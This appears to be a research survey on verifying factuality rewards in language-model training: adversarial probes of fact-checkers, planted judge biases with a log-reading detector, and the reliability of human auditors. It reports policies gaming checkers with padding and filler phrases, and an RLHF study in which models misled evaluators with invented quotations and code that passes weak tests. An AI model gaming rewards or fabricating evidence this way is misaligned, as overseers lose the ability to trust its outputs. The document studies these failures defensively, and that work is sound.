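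That conclusion is better supported for the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, than for the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini agrees with the experts less than the panel does, and a rise of 26 points in medicine is hard to attribute to panel errors unless those errors became much more common during training. GPT-OSS-120B agrees with the experts as much as the panel does, so these scores give little reason to side with the panel when it rejects a criterion that GPT-OSS-120B credits. Some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected under the strong verifier may have been deserved.

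Requiring a unanimous rejection protects against errors made by only one judge, but not against errors that all three share. The unanimous verdicts match the experts no better than those of single panel members do. Each panel member agrees with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. Percent agreement and macro-F1 are different measures, but the contrast suggests that the three models agree with one another more than with the experts.

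The experts also graded answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, on other rubrics, and never saw an answer from a trained policy. Training might have changed the panel's error rates, so the comparison leaves out the answers for which it matters most. Experts could check these by labelling a sample of the newly credited criteria from late checkpoints, including some that the panel accepted.

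## Testing the checker with inputs built to fool it

Human experts and held-out judges have to work out which of the policy's claims are true. A team can avoid that work by building the test answers itself. If it changes a date in a correct answer, it knows that one claim is now false. If it only rewords the answer, it knows that the accuracy is unchanged. It then runs the checker on both versions to see whether the score falls for the wrong date and stays the same for the rewording. This is called *adversarial probing*, and each test answer is a *probe*.

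Probes with planted errors also directly measure the false-credit rate. If a team plants 300 false claims and the checker credits 60 of them, the rate on those claims is 20%, and the team doesn't need to do any further fact-checking.

### Phrases with no content

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six tools that score how well a summary agrees with its source. QuestEval compares answers to questions, SummaC-Conv uses an entailment classifier, and UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained specifically for evaluation. The sixth tool prompts GPT-4o-mini for a score. To find text that might inflate the scores, they looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the highest-scoring summaries. They then tried a sentence fragment taken from these pairs, which conveys no facts, and a stock sentence asserting that the summary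 matches the document.

Replacing the real summary with a phrase raised the scores from SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by more than 0.2 on average, on scales from 0 to 1. Appending a phrase to the real summary raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as having a person correct the summary's actual errors. These increases were often larger than the difference in scores between summaries from GPT-4 or Gemini and those from much smaller models. In an example that Ramprasad and Wallace label as cherry-picked, MiniCheck's score for a claim rose from 0.005 to 0.49. The GPT-4o-mini judge's scores barely changed.

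Ramprasad and Wallace's search resembles reinforcement learning, since both produce more of what scored well. They did not train a policy, but one trained against one of the four vulnerable tools could plausibly find similar phrases, because training uses far more samples than their search did.

The GPT-4o-mini judge had a different weakness, which was that it relied partly on prior knowledge. In one test, it scored two summaries of documents altered to contradict well-known facts. One summary followed the altered document, and the other was true in the real world but unsupported by the document. The judge scored the unsupported summary higher in 3.1% of cases, against 0.2% with unaltered documents. Roit and colleagues' entailment classifier may also have relied on prior knowledge when it accepted details missing from the article.

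### True claims that tell the reader nothing

A checker can also give a poor text a high score while judging every claim correctly. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the small open model Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write poor biographies that would score well. Some versions wrote statements that would be true of almost anyone in the subject's position, while others repeated a few safe facts in different words. The table gives scores in percent with and without CORE, the filter they propose as a remedy. FActScore graded biographies of 112 people, and SAFE, which checks claims against search results, graded answers to medical questions.

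| Text | FActScore | FActScore with CORE | SAFE, medical | SAFE with CORE, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 | 83.4 | 71.3 |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0 | 36.2 | 83.6 | 4.2 |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0 | 21.9 | 87.3 | 1.8 |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2 | 0.7 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4 | 5.4 | 39.5 | 0.1 |

Without the filter, GPT-2's trivial biographies scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary ones. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model has to produce at least one correct fact about a person before it can repeat it.

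Padding can hide real errors too. Suppose an answer has 20 claims, 12 of them true, for a precision of 60%. If half of the true claims become false, precision drops to 30%. Adding 15 trivial true claims brings it back to 21 out of 35, or 60%. Jiang and colleagues tested this by corrupting about half the supported claims in ordinary biographies, then appending sentences from the tuned models. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the clean originals.

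A human audit that measures only accuracy would also miss this kind of padding. To notice it, auditors would have to count each repeated claim only once and record which claims are informative.

CORE does this automatically, between the step that extracts claims and the step that verifies them. It chooses the set of claims with the largest total weight,

maximize Σ w(c) over the selected claims c,

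under two conditions. No selected claim may entail another, so ten paraphrases of one fact count once. At least a set share of the selected claims must also follow from the sentences they came from, which guards against extraction errors. The weight measures how surprising a claim is, given stock statements such as "this is a person" or "this person is famous":

w(c) = the minimum, over stock statements h, of −log P(c | h)

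A claim that is 90% likely to be true of any famous person has a weight of about 0.1, while one that is 1% likely has a weight of 4.6. In the experiments, CORE dropped claims that the stock statements entailed.

The weighting also removes the benefit of listing alternatives. If an answer claims that a coin landed both heads and tails, an extractor can split this into two claims, one of which must be right, so the answer gets 50% precision. CORE keeps the combined claim when it is more surprising than its parts put together, and since this one is impossible, the answer scores zero.

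With CORE, none of the tuned models outscored Mistral's ordinary text, and in the padding experiment, no corrupted biography scored higher than its clean version. But ordinary medical answers also lost 12 points, either because they contained many easy truths or because the filter discarded useful ones. Jiang and colleagues did not use human labels to find out which, because they considered reliable labels hard to obtain. Their results therefore show that CORE lowers the scores of bad text, but not that it makes the scores of ordinary text more accurate. They also caution that CORE cannot stop every kind of gaming and that it depends on the models that judge entailment and surprise. If CORE were used in a reward, training would also push the model to exploit errors in those judging models.

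The basic filter would probably miss the padding that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found in online training, because a long list of correct facts about immigration law is neither repetitive nor predictable from the statement that Leon Wildes is a person. For such cases, CORE has an optional relevance test that gives zero weight to claims from irrelevant sentences.

### Newer checkers

Researchers have since tried similar probes on newer tools and longer texts. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) had GPT-4o edit summaries in seven ways that should leave their factual consistency unchanged, including paraphrasing, simplifying and adding a sentence from the source. They tested six tools on science fiction stories, European human-rights judgments and computer science papers. MiniCheck's scores, this time from a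 version with 7 billion parameters, changed very little under most of the edits. AlignScore's scores dropped sharply when legal summaries were paraphrased or shortened.

MiniCheck's scores still shifted when an edit replaced a statement with a logically equivalent negative one, especially in the legal texts. Ramprasad and Wallace had found the same weakness in an earlier version. A training reward that penalizes negation would push a policy away from accurate sentences that contain it. Mujahid and colleagues did not test phrases without content, so their results do not show whether the newer MiniCheck resists them.

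A checker could pass all these tests by giving every answer the same score, so a probe set also needs real errors. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) start from a reference answer and have a language model write a faithful paraphrase followed by four increasingly inaccurate versions. In their example about American independence, the mildest version moves the adoption of the Declaration to August 5, 1776, and the most severe has the colonies leaving Spanish rule. A good checker should rank all five versions from most to least accurate. They found that a tool that splits answers into claims and compares them with the reference tracked the growing inaccuracy better than judges that grade the whole answer from one prompt. The paper appeared in September 2026, but its experiments are unchanged from a 2025 workshop version.

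The two results are compatible, even though Ramprasad and Wallace's most robust tool was a prompted judge, because ignoring filler and ranking degrees of error are different abilities and the studies used different tools. The claim-based tool also had the correct answer to compare against, which a checker used in training on open-ended questions does not have.

Planted errors may be easier to spot than the errors a policy makes on its own. In the mildest version of the independence answer, the holiday is still called the Fourth of July and the vote for independence is still "two days earlier, on July 2", so a judge who knew no history could notice that August 5 doesn't fit. When a policy invents a date for an obscure person, the rest of the answer usually doesn't contradict it.

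### Checking the probes themselves

If an edit meant to preserve meaning actually changes it, a checker may be right to change its score. Mujahid and colleagues used a natural-language-inference model to confirm that their edits were faithful, but several of the tools under test work the same way and could make the same mistakes. GPT-4o can also easily make errors when rewriting a legal statement as an equivalent negative. Some of the apparent failures on negation could therefore be faults in the probes.

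*The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest in three rounds. Teams first built systems that used Wikipedia to label short claims as supported, refuted or undecidable. They then wrote adversarial claims to fool the systems, and finally tried to repair the systems. The organizers reviewed every adversarial claim for grammar, correct labelling and compliance with the rules. Depending on the team, between 65% and 91% passed.

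A related experiment shows how much this review matters. In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues tested six systems on claims rewritten by several automatic methods, and annotated about 100 claims from each method to estimate how many were valid. They scored each method by its *potency*:

potency = share of valid probes × average failure rate of the systems

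| Method | Failure rate (%) | Valid probes (%) | Potency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rewriting rules | 63.2 | 89.5 | 56.5 |
| Unmodified claims | 44.8 | 97.0 | 43.5 |
| Automatically learned rules (best version) | 57.8 | 62.5 | 36.2 |
| Automatic paraphrasing | 65.6 | 34.0 | 22.3 |

Paraphrasing caused the most failures but had the lowest potency, because about 66 of every 100 paraphrased probes were invalid, meaning ungrammatical or wrongly labelled. The systems also failed on about 66 of every 100, so in principle every failure could have been on an invalid probe. With the hand-written rules, the systems failed on 63 of every 100 probes and only about 10 were invalid, so they must have failed on at least 59% of the valid ones, a clearly higher failure rate than on the unmodified claims.

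Potency is useful for ranking methods, but it is not the failure rate on valid probes. A team testing its own checker needs that rate, which means removing invalid probes before counting failures. *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2019) starts with the failure rate on valid probes when defining its score in a baseline for the competition, then reduces the score for rejected probes.

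Gharsallah and colleagues had two evaluators compare 100 of their machine-written probes with versions written by an expert, without knowing which was which. The evaluators rated 85% of the pairs as ties. A tie shows that the machine's version was about as good as the expert's, but because the evaluators could also reject both versions, this comparison is a weaker check than the FEVER organizers' check of each probe against its label.

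### Planted biases and a detector

Probes test a checker on fixed text. Wang and colleagues extended the idea to whole training runs by planting known flaws in the judge. One was the self-praise bonus, which their policies learned to exploit. The other biases gave the same 0.5 bonus for certain words, warm closing phrases or a particular format. Because they could date the start of exploitation, they could also test whether a detector found it.

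They defined the onset from two measurements. The first is how much the bonus raised the average reward, which equals 0.5 times the share of answers that earned it. The second is how common the trait was among answers with near-maximum rewards. They smoothed both over five steps. The thresholds for the reward increase were 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, which meant that at least 16%, 20% or 24% of answers had to earn the bonus. The thresholds for the trait were 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. For each of the twelve combinations, they found the first step at which both thresholds were met, and they took the most common of these steps as the onset.

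This onset marks when a trait becomes common. It can come before overoptimization because the definition does not require the reward without the bonus to stall or fall. That reward also comes from a language model with its own biases, so it is an imperfect reference for quality.

The policies began exploiting some biases much sooner than others. Wang and colleagues measured how often the trait each bias favored appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. Two runs had the self-praise bias, one on instruction-following prompts and one on medical prompts. In both, self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, with odds ratios near 0.55, and exploitation took more than 450 steps to emerge. In the other four runs, the odds ratios ranged from 0.86 to 1.09, and exploitation emerged between steps 68 and 301. Six runs are too few to establish this pattern, but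 if it also holds for factuality, a policy would first exploit checker errors that reward traits found in good answers, such as an encyclopedic tone.

The detector is a language-model agent that reads the training log after the run ends. It sees the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, proposes a shortcut the policy may have learned, measures how common it is and narrows down when it began. Wang and colleagues compared it with general coding agents and with simpler monitors that examine three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

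| Detector | Runs detected, out of 6 | Total error in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 6 | 120 |
| Specialized agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 6 | 167 |
| Coding agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 6 | 198 |
| Coding agent, Claude Sonnet | 6 | 269 |
| Coding agent, Claude Opus | 6 | 274 |
| Coding agent, Claude Haiku | 6 | 420 |
| Fixed monitor without scores | 3 | 217 (three runs) |
| Fixed monitor with scores | 3 | 300 (three runs) |

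The best agent was off by an average of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the format bias, which the agent dated to step 383 instead of 301. That bias spread so gradually that its onset ranged from step 301 to 443 across the twelve threshold combinations. On the other five runs, the average error was under eight steps. The fixed monitors used the same Qwen3.5-plus model as the best agent, so the freedom to search and compare steps seems to matter more than the model.

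The comparison used only runs in which exploitation occurred, so the errors in the table do not measure false alarms. Exploitation did not appear in two of the original eight settings, and those runs would have been natural controls. The agent also had the complete log, including late answers in which the shortcut was obvious. Detecting the shortcut at step 130 from only the first 130 steps would be harder.

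The bigger limitation for factuality is that the planted biases are visible in the text. Simple pattern rules could detect all of them, and the agent's tools included checks for known shortcuts. A false birth date, by contrast, looks like a true one. An agent that compares early and late answers might notice that a policy has started giving more dates, but it would have to look them up to learn whether they are right. Wang and colleagues did not plant a bias of this kind, but a factual version of the testbed could add a bonus for false claims of a known type and measure how soon human auditors notice them.

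### A fixed probe set as a monitor

Once people have confirmed that a set of probes is valid, a team can reuse it with little extra work. The team records the checker's verdict on every claim and reruns the set whenever the checker changes, such as when it gets a new judge model, a revised prompt, a different claim extractor or an updated copy of Wikipedia. Commercial models and search engines can change without notice, so a checker that depends on them also needs regular runs.

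Using the same probes each time makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose a checker credits 60 of 300 planted false claims before an update and 80 afterward. If the two results came from separate sets of claims, the standard error of the 6.7-point rise would be about 3.4 points, so it could be chance. With the same claims both times, only those with changed verdicts matter. If 30 gained credit and 10 lost it, the standard error is

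√(30 + 10 − 20²/300) / 300 ≈ 2.1 points,

and chance is an unlikely explanation.

Recording the evidence the checker retrieves, as well as the label it assigns, can reveal retrieval failures that a test of labels alone would miss. In the FEVER competition, nine valid probes restated Wikipedia sentences in unfamiliar wording. The systems gave the right label 43% of the time but never found the right evidence.

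Developers also need to keep some probes away from anyone improving the checker. The FEVER organizers released half of each team's probes for repairs and kept the other half as a blind test. Otherwise, a developer can fix the released examples without fixing the weakness they expose.

But even a well-kept probe set cannot detect overoptimization against a fixed checker, because the probes contain none of the policy's answers. Since the probes are fixed too, the results will be the same at the first checkpoint and the last, apart from random variation, however much the policy has changed.

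The false-credit rate shows why this matters. Sort false claims into types, let b_k be the share of type k that the checker credits, and let q_k be that type's share of all the policy's false claims. Then

b = Σ q_k · b_k

Suppose the checker credits 60% of invented details that its sources do not mention and 10% of claims that its sources contradict. If invented details make up 20% of the policy's false claims at the start of training, the overall false-credit rate is 20%. If training raises their share to 80%, the overall rate rises to 50%, even though the rate for each type stays the same. The probe set can measure the rate for each type, but detecting the change in mix requires a person to find the false claims in a sample of the policy's own answers.

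A probe set also misses types of error that nobody thought of. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues discovered the padding with irrelevant truths by reading their policy's answers, and Mahmoud and colleagues sorted their verifier's failures into types only after training had produced thousands of them. When auditors find a false claim that the checker credited, the team can add it to the probe set to test whether a later version of the checker makes the same mistake.

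## How far human fact-checkers can be trusted as the reference

Finding the false claims in a policy's own answers requires human fact-checkers, who also miss errors. The calculations so far have mostly treated their labels as correct. Missing a constant share of false claims makes an audit less sensitive, but if that share rises during training, it can completely hide a loss of accuracy.

### The FActScore protocol

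Min and colleagues recruited freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork who listed fact-checking as their expertise. Each passed a two-hour qualification test and earned $15 to $25 an hour. Other annotators had already prepared the claims by correcting a list from InstructGPT, splitting claims in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%.

Each fact-checker received three biographies of the same person, one from each system, and went through them sentence by sentence. Every claim got one of three labels:

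- "Supported" meant that Wikipedia showed the claim to be definitely correct. The fact-checker also had to select the sentence that proved it.
- "Not-supported" meant that Wikipedia contradicted the claim or did not settle it.
- "Irrelevant" meant that the claim had nothing to do with the prompt, or that it elaborated on an earlier claim that was false.

Fact-checkers could search all of Wikipedia but could not use other sources or their own knowledge. They had to read each claim in context. If a sentence says that Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize while she was at the Sorbonne, the claim that she was at the Sorbonne counts as supported only if she was there when she won. Misleading claims did not count as supported, even if they were literally true. For example, Liz Taylor and Richard Burton did divorce, but they later remarried, so the claim that they divorced is unsupported in a biography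 that leaves out the remarriage.

This work cost $4 per biography, which pays for 10 to 16 minutes at those wages. The average biography had about 34 claims, so a fact-checker had less than half a minute for each, including the time to select evidence and rewrite faulty sentences.

*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent figure. Its annotators compared pairs of long answers with a reference answer, after reaching 90% consistency on a trial set. They earned $2 per question, and each question required four to six comparisons of about seven minutes each. Taken literally, these figures imply pay of only $3 to $4 an hour, so they are a poor guide to what careful work costs. If an auditor spent three minutes on each of 34 claims at $20 an hour, one biography would cost $34.

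Two fact-checkers labelled 10% of the FActScore tasks. They agreed on 96% of InstructGPT's claims, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of those from PerplexityAI, the most accurate system. Min and colleagues describe PerplexityAI's errors as subtler because it already searches for evidence. A policy that becomes more accurate during training may likewise give its auditors harder cases.

Only 21% of the disagreements were plain mistakes. Min and colleagues attribute about 70% to debatable claims, such as "Gerhard Fischer is an inventor". He is called an inventor in the title of his Wikipedia article, but he commercialized the metal detector rather than inventing it. Fact-checkers also rejected some true claims. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 PerplexityAI claims labelled unsupported and found three labelling errors. In one, the evidence that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul* was on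 the newspaper's page instead of his own.

### When a checker beats the annotators

The strongest evidence against human audits comes from *Long-form Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the search-based checker SAFE. The researchers ran SAFE on about 16,000 claims that Min and colleagues' annotators had labelled. SAFE, which was more than twenty times cheaper than the annotators, gave the same label 72% of the time. The researchers then searched the whole web to settle a random sample of 100 disagreements. SAFE was right in 76, the annotators in 19 and neither in five.

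If those rates hold for all the disagreements, the annotators were wrong on about 23% of claims and SAFE on about 7%, not counting claims that both got wrong. A team with these figures could reasonably question paying people to audit the more accurate checker.

The 23% error rate is much higher than the agreement between annotators would suggest. Min and colleagues report that annotators agreed 91% of the time on average. If two people make independent errors on yes-or-no labels, that level of agreement means each is wrong only about 5% of the time. The annotators must therefore have shared many errors, or many of the apparent errors came from the rules they followed. The annotators could use only Wikipedia, while SAFE and the adjudicators searched the web, and the annotators also marked some true claims as irrelevant. Agreement between annotators measures how consistently they applied the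 protocol, which can itself produce wrong labels.

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, avoided this ambiguity by generating two long factual answers to each prompt and adding factual errors to one. Three non-expert annotators then said which answer they preferred. They called 18% of pairs a tie and chose the answer without added errors in about 77% of the rest, so they identified the better answer only about 63% of the time. Adding a fact-checking tool based on SAFE raised a simple GPT-4o judge's score from 63% to 81%. Because the annotators were asked for a preference, they may have been judging style as much as facts, so an audit has to ask about each claim.

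Neither study shows that a checker can replace an audit during training. SAFE outperformed human annotators who had seconds per claim, on answers from systems not trained against SAFE. Its 7% error rate may not hold for a policy trained against it. Wei and colleagues also relied on people to decide whether SAFE or the annotators were right. Their result is a good reason to give auditors more time and wider access to evidence.

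### Evaluators who were easier to mislead after training

More time may not be enough if training makes errors more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people accepted a model's wrong answers before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries. The study used two tasks with known correct answers.

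For question answering, the policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. For programming, the policy wrote a Python program. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could write and run their own tests.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering policy from Llama-2-7B with two rewards. One came from a task-specific reward model, trained to predict the judgments of people who had assessed similar arguments without a time limit. The other came from a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The programming policy received a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

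After a trial round that removed careless workers, 35 evaluators judged the answers and 10 students judged the programs. They assessed 250 questions per task and never saw the same question twice. They did not know whether an output came from before or after training, and they earned more money for correct verdicts. The table gives percentages. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

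| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluator error rate, before → after | False-positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The policies' correctness barely improved, so the higher approval was mostly undeserved. Evaluators did not seem to try less hard. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy. Depending on the setup, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the policies were trained, so the result does not depend on a few evaluators who were easily misled.

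Before training, the policy's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, and some defended both choices. After training, it argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. In one case it produced a quotation full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The programs it wrote after training were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote.

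These evaluators were poor judges from the start, with an error rate above 40% when guessing between the two choices would give 50%. An ordinary reader would need about 15 minutes to read the passage, but evaluators had only three, so they had to rely heavily on the policy's argument. The study shows how much worse hurried people can become at judging, but it did not test people with enough time to check.

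### What carries over to factuality training

In Wen and colleagues' question-answering runs, the reward came from models of human approval. A policy that learns to win approval this way becomes harder for any human to audit, because the audit relies on the same kind of judgment the policy was trained to satisfy. Hiring more auditors of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this systematic error.

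FActScore and VeriScore do not measure human approval, so the effect should be weaker when they supply the reward. Wen and colleagues' control supports this. When they trained policies on true correctness, accuracy rose and the false-positive rate increased much less than in the main runs. Evaluators often chose "unsure" for the question-answering policy, because it had not been rewarded for writing persuasive explanations.

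But the programming run shows that an automatic reward can also make human evaluators less reliable. Wen and colleagues used two unit tests as the reward because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two humans. The policy learned to write programs that passed simple tests, which fooled the evaluators who relied on such tests.

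An automatic claim checker and a hurried human fact-checker may both accept plausible claims when the evidence is inconclusive. A policy trained against the checker would then produce more unsupported claims that human auditors also miss. Some factuality rewards also measure preference directly, which brings the training target closer to human approval. For example, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added a relevance term to VeriScore.

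Fact-checkers have one advantage over Wen and colleagues' evaluators in that they judge single claims, and a person who looks up a date of birth doesn't need to consider how persuasive the answer was. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators only whether each whole output was correct, and they leave open whether more detailed feedback would reduce the effect.

### How laboratories validate their graders

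OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a grader with web access that extracts claims from answers to realistic ChatGPT prompts and looks for major and minor errors. People who independently judged the extracted claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to identify more errors correctly than the people did, which it took as grounds for trusting the grader.

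The conclusion is hard to assess because the card does not report how many claims people checked, how many disagreements OpenAI inspected, or whether the inspectors knew which verdict came from the grader. The grader's results also raise a question about the sample. A chart in the card, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows that the grader marked as incorrect 4.5% of claims from GPT-5's reasoning model, 12.7% from its predecessor o3, 9.6% from the faster GPT-5 model and 12.9% from GPT-4o.

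The sample may have contained an unusually large share of claims that the grader had rejected, in which case 75% understates how often people would agree with the grader on ordinary answers. In an ordinary sample, the grader would have rejected at most 13% of the claims. Even if people had accepted all of those, they would account for only 13 of the 25 points of disagreement. The other 12 would have to be claims that the grader accepted and people rejected, which fits poorly with OpenAI's finding that the grader catches more errors.

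A single agreement rate also can't show whether the grader is equally reliable on each model. Grader error is unlikely to explain all of GPT-5's large advantage over o3, but confirming a small difference between two checkpoints would require separate human checks of each. The card also describes a second, o3-based grader for public factuality benchmarks, which can mark a claim as true, false or unsure. OpenAI reports no human check of this grader in the same section.

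Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5* reports that OpenAI tested the factuality of its later GPT-5.5 model on conversations in which users had flagged an error. OpenAI reported that individual claims from the new model were 23% more likely to be correct. Mowshowitz points out that such a test should slightly favor any new model, because it consists of the old model's failures. The test also includes only errors that users noticed. If training makes false claims more convincing, users will flag fewer of them, so fewer will reach the test.

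### The arithmetic of missed errors

Let m be the *miss rate*, the share of false claims that auditors accept, and r the share of true claims that they reject. With p as true accuracy,

audited accuracy = p·(1 − r) + (1 − p)·m.

The formula for audited accuracy has the same form as the one for the checker's score, because auditors also make mistakes. Suppose auditors never reject a true claim but accept 30% of false ones. If true accuracy falls 10 points, from 70% to 60%, audited accuracy falls only 7 points, from 79% to 72%.

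The sample size needed to detect a change is inversely proportional to the square of the change, so if the measured change is only 70% of the true one, the sample must be about twice as large (1/0.7²). In this example the multiplier is closer to 1.7, because proportions of 79% and 72% vary less from sample to sample than 70% and 60% do.

A rising miss rate is more dangerous because a larger audit sample does not correct for it. If the miss rate grows from 30% to 50% while true accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, audited accuracy rises from 79% to 80%. With the miss rates from Wen and colleagues' task-specific run, 41% and 65%, the same fall in true accuracy would appear in the audit as a gain of almost four points.

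The same calculation can also show when a result is robust to missed errors. For FactTune's biographies, if the workers' miss rate started at 30%, it would have had to rise to 74% to produce the 26-point gain they measured with no real improvement.

The gap between checker and auditors has the same problem. If neither rejects true claims,

checker score − audited accuracy = (1 − p)·(b − m),

where b is the checker's false-credit rate. Suppose accuracy stays at 60% while b rises from 20% to 50% and m from 10% to 40%. The true gap grows from 8 points to 20, but the audited gap stays at 4. Auditors can see the checker's growing generosity only to the extent that their own miss rate doesn't grow with it.

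If a team knows both error rates, it can correct the result:

p = (audited accuracy − m) / (1 − r − m).

With an audited accuracy of 80%, a miss rate of 50% and no rejected true claims, this gives the correct accuracy of 60%. Like the checker's error rates, m and r must be measured on the current checkpoint.

### Keeping the human reference reliable

Auditors first need a common list of claims. *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025) describes an attempt to have people split German administrative documents into single facts. Even after several rounds of increasingly detailed guidelines, agreement still varied widely, especially on how finely to divide the text. Giving each auditor a separate list would repeat the counting problem in FactTune's human check. The team should settle the list before labelling starts, but let auditors add claims that the extractor missed.

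Auditors should each see answers from early and late checkpoints in random order, without the checkpoint's name. Otherwise, an auditor who becomes stricter over several weeks will make later checkpoints look less accurate, and one who expects progress may rate them too favorably. Auditors may still guess the checkpoint, because trained policies often write longer or simpler answers. Showing claims one at a time would hide the style but also remove the context that FActScore's instructions require.

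Auditors should also not see the checker's verdict. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) reviewed summaries on which the original human labels and two language models did not all agree. Two of the researchers adjudicated, and they saw the models' verdicts and explanations. When both models contradicted the human label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of cases on one dataset and 87% on the other. The original labels may well have been wrong, but the models' explanations may also have persuaded the adjudicators, and a blinded review could have separated these two effects.

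Auditors need to find the evidence through their own searches. They can start from a quotation or link supplied by the policy, but Wen and colleagues' policy gained approval by inventing such material. Teams also need to prevent auditors from passing the work to a chatbot, which would make the audit automatic too, with errors like the checker's. Wen and colleagues disabled copying in the programming interface and dismissed workers whose evaluations read like ChatGPT's.

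A second annotator reduces misses. If two people each miss 30% of false claims independently, and an adjudicator correctly settles every disagreement, only 9% of false claims are missed. But annotators share some errors. Kohli estimates that ten annotators are worth four to six independent ones, which implies an error correlation of about 0.07 to 0.17 and would raise the miss rate to between 10% and 13%. Annotators could share more errors on convincing false claims than they did on Kohli's task.

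In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators agreed on 87.8% of 49 claims. Three automatic judges matched the first annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and the second on 80% to 90%. The annotators labelled different samples, which could explain part of this gap, but GPT-5.2 was also stricter than the second annotator about claims that overstated their evidence. With only one annotator, a team can't distinguish such differences in strictness from real changes in accuracy.

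If adjudicators review only the passages on which two annotators disagree, they won't catch errors that both annotators missed. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) added a GPT-5 judge to find more of the errors in medical answers. Of the 834 passages sent for adjudication, 402 came from disagreements between annotators and another 389 from disagreements with the judge. A judge used this way should be held out from training, and adjudicators should not know which passages it flagged.

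Even then, nobody rechecks claims that all the judges and annotators accept. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), which reviewed 46 disagreements between models and human labels, acknowledges the same problem but suggests that shared errors are probably very rare. However, Kohli's nine judges were wrong about 9% of the time when they all agreed. A team therefore needs experts with no time limit to recheck a random sample of accepted claims. In the example where the miss rate rose from 30% to 50%, 11% of the accepted claims were false at the earlier checkpoint and 25% at the later one. Rechecking 100 accepted claims from each checkpoint would usually reveal the difference.

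A cheaper way to keep estimating the miss rate is to mix claims already confirmed as true or false into the auditors' work, unmarked, and count the mistakes. If auditors accept 30 of 100 planted false claims, the estimated miss rate is 30%, with a standard error of 4.6 points. At an audited accuracy of 79%, that uncertainty contributes about two points to the standard error of the corrected accuracy. The false claims should resemble the current policy's errors, since crude alterations are easier to spot. Confirmed errors from earlier audits are a good source, provided the auditors haven't seen them.

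Finally, auditors need an "undecidable" label for claims they cannot settle after a proper search, which FActScore's protocol lacked. If auditors find 70% of claims true, 20% false and 10% undecidable, accuracy lies between 70% and 80%, assuming the other labels are right. A team should report that range and track the undecidable share across checkpoints. If that share rises from 5% to 15%, the policy may have moved toward claims that neither the checker nor the auditors can verify.

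## How many responses a human audit needs

An audit covers only a sample of a policy's responses, so the measured gap would vary slightly from sample to sample even if the auditors made no mistakes. The audit has to be large enough to distinguish a real change in the gap from this sampling noise. The required size depends mostly on the smallest change the team wants to detect, and halving that change quadruples the number of responses needed.

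The example in this section compares a baseline checkpoint, saved before training against the checker, with one later checkpoint. Auditors label claims from both, and the team tests whether the gap between the checker's results and the auditors' labels has changed. The calculation assumes that the auditors' labels are correct. It also assumes one planned comparison, because repeated comparisons raise the chance of a false alarm.

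### Claims needed to detect a change in the gap

For each claim, write 1 for "true" and 0 for "false" and subtract the auditor's verdict from the checker's. The result is 1 for undeserved credit, −1 for withheld credit and 0 when the two agree. Its average is the gap. If checker and auditor disagree on a share q of claims, the squared result averages q, so

variance = q − gap² ≈ q.

The approximation is good when the gap is small, since a gap of 0.10 subtracts only 0.01. With n independent claims from each checkpoint, the change in the gap has a standard error of √(2q/n).

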